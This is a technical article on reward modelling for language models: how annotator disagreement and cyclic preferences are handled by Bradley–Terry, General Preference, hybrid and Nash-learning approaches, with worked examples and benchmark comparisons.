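| Label | Both standard deviations 0.3 | Both standard deviations 2 |
|---|---|---|
| A significantly better | 0% | 30% |
| A slightly better | 12% | 13% |
| Tie | 76% | 14% |
| B slightly better | 12% | 13% |
| B significantly better | 0% | 30% |

An ordinary reward model would give A and B equal scores in both cases.

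The method depends on grades, which developers usually discard before training. If annotators record only which answer is better, doubling every mean and standard deviation leaves the predictions unchanged, but with grades, the thresholds of 0.5 and 1.5 fix the scale. An earlier model of this type, from Siththaranjan and colleagues, used only which answer was better and treated the two rewards as independent. When Zhang and colleagues tested it on MultiPref, its accuracy was 53.3%, barely above chance. Their own model changed both the loss and the treatment of correlation, so the comparison does not show which change helped.

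On MultiPref, the new model's AUROC for finding contested pairs was 0.615, compared with 0.438 to 0.458 for Bradley–Terry models, and its accuracy was about the same as theirs, at 66.4%. Two much larger public reward models, with 27 billion and 70 billion parameters, had AUROCs of 0.494 and 0.400, so size alone does not make a model good at finding contested pairs. The gain on HelpSteer2 was smaller, from at most 0.489 to 0.582. A different model, which predicts how many annotators will give an answer each score from 1 to 5, reached 0.648 there but lost about two points of accuracy.

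An AUROC of 0.615 is still low for practical use. About 11% of MultiPref pairs are contested, meaning they have significant preferences on both sides. If the model's contestedness scores follow normal distributions with equal spread for contested and other pairs, flagging the top-scoring tenth of pairs would catch fewer than one in five contested pairs, and about four in five flagged pairs would not be contested.

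The five-point model may be more useful for finding contested prompts. Zhang and colleagues used it to rank prompts from WildBench, a benchmark for AI judges, by how likely answers were to receive both very low and very high scores. Among the 50 most divisive prompts, which they read, 21 had some answers that complied with the request and others that refused, and eight had several reasonable interpretations. It would help to know how common such cases are among the other prompts.

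The developer still has to decide what to do with a contested answer. Training on the mean alone ignores the disagreement. Subtracting the standard deviation from the mean would favour answers that few people dislike, so an answer with a mean of 1.5 and a standard deviation of 0.3 would beat one with a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 2. This protects people who would hate the second answer, but it also rewards bland answers.

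Ranking answers by their mean scores also rules out cycles, even if the predicted distributions contain one. Suppose answer A always gets 3 points out of 5. B gets 2 points from 60% of people and 5 from the rest, and C gets 4 points from 60% and 1 from the rest. If the ratings are independent, A beats B 60% of the time, B beats C 64% of the time, and C beats A 60% of the time. The five-point model could represent these distributions, but ranking by mean puts B first (3.2), A second (3) and C third (2.8).

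### Rewards for different people

A developer who knows which annotator gave each label can train the reward model to predict individual preferences. One simple version gives every annotator $u$ a set of weights:

$$r_u(x,y) = r(x,y) + w_u \cdot f(x,y).$$

Here $r$ is a shared score, $f$ lists qualities of the answer such as length and formality, and $w_u$ contains the weight this annotator gives each quality. The developer can choose the qualities or let the network learn them. A group version uses the same weights for everyone in a group.

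Training separate rewards for different groups can remove some cycles without deleting a label. The pooled preferences of the three equal groups form a cycle, but each group has a consistent ranking, so three separate rewards can represent them all. Separate rewards cannot represent the cyclic preferences of a single person who follows May's rule, because each person still has only one score per answer.

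Learning each annotator's weights takes many labels. If an annotator chooses the shorter answer 60% of the time, the developer needs enough labels to distinguish her from someone with no preference about length. With 75 labels, about the average for a HelpSteer2 annotator, the standard error of her share is nearly 6 percentage points, so the 10-point difference would be hard to detect. With 225 labels, the MultiPref average, the standard error is about 3 points. Estimating weights for several qualities at once takes more labels. Grouping annotators reduces the number needed from each person, but the developer must then find the groups. Age, education and politics predict preferences poorly, so annotators' earlier choices are a better guide.

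According to Zhang and colleagues, earlier work on personalised and similar reward models relied on simulated disagreements, in which the researchers chose what people disagreed about and how often. Such experiments can show that a method recovers known differences, but real annotators may differ in ways the simulation left out, and they also contradict themselves.

Personalised rewards are most useful when the finished chatbot has information about its user. It can then follow the reward of a similar annotator, or update its estimate of the user's preferences as the user makes choices. For an unknown user, the developer must combine the annotators' rewards, and a simple average can be misleading because a Bradley–Terry score gap measures how consistently a person chooses, which may differ from how much she cares. Someone who picks the short answer 95% of the time has a gap of 2.94, while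 someone who picks the long one 70% of the time has a gap of 0.85 in the other direction. The short answer gets the higher average score, even if the second person cares much more about getting the long one.

### Vectors that can form a cycle

A pair model takes a prompt and two answers as input and predicts which answer people will prefer. It can represent any pattern of preferences, including a cycle. But its prediction may change when the answers swap places, and comparing every pair among 20 answers takes 190 runs. A reward model needs only 20 runs because it scores each answer separately.

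*Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* introduces a compromise called the General Preference Model. It reads each answer once, as a reward model does, but gives it a vector, or list of numbers, instead of a single score. In the simplest version, answer A has the vector $(a_1, a_2)$ and B has $(b_1, b_2)$, and the score of A against B is

$$s(A \succ B) = a_1 b_2 - a_2 b_1.$$

The logistic function turns this score into the probability that A is preferred. Swapping the answers only reverses the sign of the score. This property, called antisymmetry, guarantees that the probabilities that A and B are preferred add up to 100% whichever answer comes first.

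To represent a cycle, place three answers around a circle, 120 degrees apart:

- A is at (1, 0).
- B is at (−0.5, 0.87).
- C is at (−0.5, −0.87).

The score of A against B is 1 × 0.87 − 0 × (−0.5) = 0.87. The scores of B against C and C against A are also 0.87, so each answer has a 70% probability of beating the next. For vectors of length one, the score is the sine of the anticlockwise angle from the first answer to the second. The model also learns a scale for each prompt. A scale of 0.8 reduces each score to 0.69 and each probability to two thirds, which matches the preferences of the three equal groups.

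The Bradley–Terry model is a special case. If A has the vector $(r_A, 1)$ and B has $(r_B, 1)$, the formula gives $r_A - r_B$. For longer vectors, the model applies the formula to each pair of numbers and adds the results. With enough numbers per answer, it can represent any set of pairwise probabilities strictly between 0 and 1. The trained versions used between two and eight numbers per answer.

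### What the cyclic tests show

On the four sets of constructed cycles, the General Preference Model predicted every comparison correctly, while a Bradley–Terry model scored between 50.0% and 62.9%. The highest score a Bradley–Terry model can get on three-way cycles is 66.7%, because it gives each answer a single score, which can match only two of the three labels in a cycle.

The perfect scores are also weak evidence of how the models would perform on new prompts. The models went through this small dataset 50 times in training, and *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* reports accuracy on the same dataset, although with different comparison pairs. More importantly, the researchers built the cycles by switching the rating criterion in UltraFeedback, so the tests show only that the model can represent a cycle. The paper also gives UltraFeedback examples that it argues are cycles without a change of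 criterion, but they are too few to show how common cycles are in human preferences, and they rely on AI ratings.

The General Preference Model also did better on RewardBench, where a model has to pick the better of two answers. Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity*, later repeated this comparison and added a hybrid model of their own:

| Model | Gemma-2B, original | Gemma-2B, repeat | Llama-3.1-8B, original | Llama-3.1-8B, repeat |
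|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry | 74.9% | 79.8% | 90.6% | 90.5% |
| General Preference Model, 2 numbers | 80.3% | 81.0% | 91.4% | 91.1% |
| General Preference Model, 4 numbers | 80.4% | 80.8% | 91.6% | 91.1% |
| Hybrid, 2 numbers and a score | – | 82.2% | – | 91.8% |

The original paper's best result for Gemma-2B, with six numbers, was 82.3%, 7.4 percentage points above the Bradley–Terry model. In the repeat, the gap shrank to about one point, mainly because the Bradley–Terry model scored much higher than it had in the original paper.

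Even a reliable gain on RewardBench would not be evidence of cycles in people's preferences. Each test item has a better and a worse answer, so a good enough model that gives each answer a single score could get every item right. The gain may instead come from the extra numbers making the model easier to train or letting it adapt better to each prompt.

### Separating the ranking from the cycle

A vector of two numbers represents an ordinary ranking poorly. Suppose five answers sit 40 degrees apart on the circle, each beating all those after it. The best answer scores 0.98 against the third but only 0.34 against the fifth, because the score is the sine of the angle between two answers, which falls beyond 90 degrees. The model would be less confident that the best answer beats the worst than that it beats the middle one.

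A two-number vector also cannot represent an answer that beats all three members of a cycle. An answer beats only those less than 180 degrees anticlockwise from it, and three answers spaced 120 degrees apart cannot all fit within that half-circle.

Huang and colleagues address this with the Hybrid Reward-Cyclic model, which adds an ordinary score to the vector:

$$s(A \succ B) = (r_A - r_B) + c(A, B).$$

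The cyclic part $c$ has the same form as in the General Preference Model. Suppose $c$ always stays between -0.8 and 0.8, and A, B and C form a cycle and all have a score of 0. A fourth answer with a score of 2 then beats each of them at least 77% of the time, whatever its vector.

Longer vectors can also represent a cycle together with an answer that beats every answer in it. Huang and colleagues argue that for any fixed vector length, some cycles make such an answer impossible. But their proof considers only one arrangement of the vectors, and with four or more numbers per answer, a different arrangement produces the same cycle and allows an answer that beats the rest. Their claim may hold for other cycles, but the stronger argument for the hybrid model is that it makes such patterns easier to learn.

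The researchers tested this with four answers per prompt, where one answer beat the other three and those three formed a cycle. Accuracy first rose from about 50% to 75% as the models learned the three comparisons involving the best answer, then towards 100% as they learned the cycle. The hybrid model completed the first stage faster than a General Preference Model with four numbers and was more accurate at the end. A General Preference Model with two numbers failed to learn the cycle. These cycles also came from switching criteria in UltraFeedback, so this is again a test of capacity.

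On RewardBench 2, where a model picks the best of several answers, the hybrid averaged 57.6% with Gemma-2B, against 55.9% for Bradley–Terry and 56.4% for the better General Preference Model. With Llama-3.1-8B it averaged 71.0%, against 70.1% for each of the others. Huang and colleagues emphasize the part of the benchmark with several equally valid answers. The scores there correspond to whole numbers of correct results out of 102, and the hybrid beat Bradley–Terry by two prompts with Gemma-2B and one with Llama-3.1-8B.

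Removing the requirement that vectors have length one lowered the Llama average by 0.97 points in one version of the hybrid and raised it by 0.58 in another. Because small design choices had effects of this size, a lead of about one point is weak evidence that the separation itself helps.

If the vectors don't average to zero, the cyclic part also contains some ranking, because some answers gain from it on average. In one trained Gemma-2B model, the average was about (0.13, −0.51), which is far from zero for vectors of length one. The Hodge decomposition avoids this by moving every average advantage into the ranking. Without that step, the size of the cyclic part is not a reliable measure of how cyclic people's preferences are.

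### What a language model should do with a cycle

Ordinary reinforcement learning looks for the answer with the highest reward. If each answer loses to another, there is no such answer, so training needs a different goal. Nash learning from human feedback, which researchers at Google DeepMind introduced, treats training as a game between two language models. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* gives the objective as

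$$\max_{\pi}\,\min_{\pi'}\; P(\pi \succ \pi').$$

Two models, $\pi$ and $\pi'$, answer the same prompt, and $P(\pi \succ \pi')$ is the probability that people prefer the answer from $\pi$. The goal is a model that does as well as possible against its strongest opponent. The solution is a Nash equilibrium, where neither model can improve its chances of being preferred by changing its answers. Because the game is symmetric, the equilibrium model wins at least half the time against any opponent, counting a tie as half a win.

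Take the symmetric cycle in which A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, each two thirds of the time. A model that always gives A wins only a third of the time against one that always gives C. A model that gives A half the time and B and C a quarter each does better, but it still wins only 46% of the time against C. If it gives each answer a third of the time, its chance of beating A is

$$\tfrac{1}{3}\cdot\tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{3}\cdot\tfrac{1}{3} + \tfrac{1}{3}\cdot\tfrac{2}{3} = \tfrac{1}{2},$$

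and the same holds against B and C. No opponent can exploit this mixture, and it is the only one with that property.

When the majorities differ, the equilibrium can favour the answer that a Bradley–Terry model ranks last. In the earlier example, 70% of people prefer A to B, 65% prefer B to C and 55% prefer C to A, and a Bradley–Terry model ranks the answers A, B, C. The equilibrium instead gives A 37.5% of the time, B 12.5% and C 50%. Each answer's share is proportional to the winning margin between the other two. C appears most often because it beats A and loses only to B, which is rare because A beats it by a wide margin. This mix makes sense as a defence against an opponent, but it is less obvious that users should get the answer with the fewest total wins half the time.

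Nash learning does not always preserve variety. The paper proves that, without ties, the equilibrium consists of a single answer if and only if that answer beats every other by a majority. In one of the paper's examples, three answers form a cycle, but a fourth beats them with 53%, 52% and 51% of the vote, so the equilibrium model always gives the fourth. If 60% of people prefer short answers to long ones, the model always gives short answers.

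According to the paper, if a fixed number of annotators rank answers according to the Luce model, the probability of an outright winner, an answer that beats all the others, approaches zero as the number of answers grows. Like the paper's result about cycles, this applies to small panels rather than to the whole population.

In practice, developers add a penalty to both sides for moving away from the starting model, which makes small majorities less decisive. With a penalty of $\beta = 0.1$ and a 60% preference for short answers, Nash learning multiplies the odds of a short answer by 2.7, while training on Bradley–Terry scores multiplies them by 58. A model that started out giving short and long answers equally often would still give long answers 27% of the time after Nash learning. The results differ because win rates stay between 0 and 1, while score gaps can grow without limit. But the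 two penalties act on different scales, and lowering the penalty in Nash learning will make short answers nearly certain again.

### Results with trained language models

Researchers usually approximate the equilibrium by self-play. The language model writes several answers to each prompt, a preference model compares them, and training makes the answers that did best more likely. The updated model then repeats the process.

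When preferences form a cycle, training can cycle too. When A is common, training makes C more likely because C beats A. Once C is common, training favors B, which beats C, and then A again, which beats B. The convergence theorems in *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* and those of Huang and colleagues apply to the average of the models from all rounds, whereas a developer would normally release only the last one.

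*Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* compared the two kinds of preference model over three rounds of training Llama-3-8B, with GPT-4-Turbo judging the results. After the third round, language models trained with the General Preference Model had higher win rates than those trained with Bradley–Terry in all four settings, but lower win rates in all four when the evaluation corrected for length. In the most extreme case, their answers averaged 3,249 tokens (words or parts of words), compared with 1,969 for Bradley–Terry. The paper suggests that the General Preference Model's vectors may better capture the value of comprehensive answers. The preference model may also have rewarded length for its own sake. People often disagree about how long an answer should be, so a method meant to respect disagreement should not simply favour longer ones.

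Huang and colleagues got better results with the hybrid model, but they gave the cyclic part relatively little influence. In round $t$ of training, they multiply the ranking part by $1 + 1/\sqrt{t}$ and the cyclic part by $1 - 1/\sqrt{t}$. The cyclic part's weight is therefore 0 in the first round, 0.29 in the second and 0.42 in the third, when the ranking part still has a weight of 1.58. With preference models based on Gemma-2B, this method reached 46.8% on Arena-Hard, compared with 40.9% for Bradley–Terry. With Llama-3.1-8B, the figures were 44.7% and 43.7%.

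The reverse schedule, which ignores the ranking part in the first round, had a lower length-corrected win rate on AlpacaEval (38.7%) than equal weights (40.6%) or the schedule that favours the ranking (41.9%). These results suggest that the ranking part accounts for most of the hybrid's performance. Training on the ranking part alone would show whether the cyclic part adds anything.

### Cost and the risk of fitting noise

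Using vectors adds little computation, but the repeated comparisons that can establish a systematic cycle are expensive to collect. When a dataset has only two answers per prompt, the model has to infer cycles from patterns across prompts, and a difference between two prompts can look like a conflict between preferences.

When three labels form a cycle by chance, a Bradley–Terry model has to treat the answers as tied, but a vector model, which can represent cycles, can learn the cycle as if it were a real preference. This does little harm if the answers are equally good, because any mixture of them is fine. But if one answer is clearly worse and two mistaken labels created the cycle, the equilibrium model might give the worse answer a third of the time.

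The same problem arises when a consistent factual error causes a cycle, because a mixture of answers would then be wrong more often than necessary.

Developers can test for overfitting by checking how well the model predicts labels from annotators it has not seen. Models that can represent cycles barely improved predictions of new Chatbot Arena votes, although cycles might matter more when comparing individual answers than when comparing whole language models. Developers have little reason to accept the added risk of overfitting until a vector model predicts repeated human labels better than a single score does.

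### A mixture of answers or a question

Even if a cycle is real, a mixture of answers may not help the people whose labels produced the cycle. Suppose the three equal groups value their favourite answer at 2, their second choice at 1 and their last choice at 0. If the language model always gives A, the accuracy group gets 2, the brevity group 1 and the clarity group 0. If it gives each answer a third of the time, each group gets 1 on average. The mixture is fairer between groups, but the average across all three groups is 1 either way.

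Asking the user whether accuracy, clarity or brevity matters most would give everyone their favourite answer, worth 2. This is better than the mixture unless the burden of answering exceeds 1, which is half the difference in value between the best and worst answers. It might for a quick factual query, but one question is probably worthwhile for a long report. If the user has already stated a preference, a personalised reward can provide the same benefit without asking.

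A mixture makes more sense when a user wants several ideas or when the system cannot ask. It does not help a single user who follows May's rule, because her cyclic preferences give her no favourite among the three answers and no reason to prefer a random choice. She too might be better served if the system asked what the answer is for.

However, training may discourage chatbots from asking clarifying questions. When Zhang and colleagues had an AI judge score replies to ambiguous prompts, those that covered several interpretations averaged 8.48 out of 10, while those that asked for clarification averaged 6.94. On six of the divisive WildBench prompts they examined, a model asked for clarification instead of answering directly, and its reply lost on five. A developer who wants a chatbot to ask users what they prefer would need to reward that behaviour deliberately, whichever preference model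 she uses.
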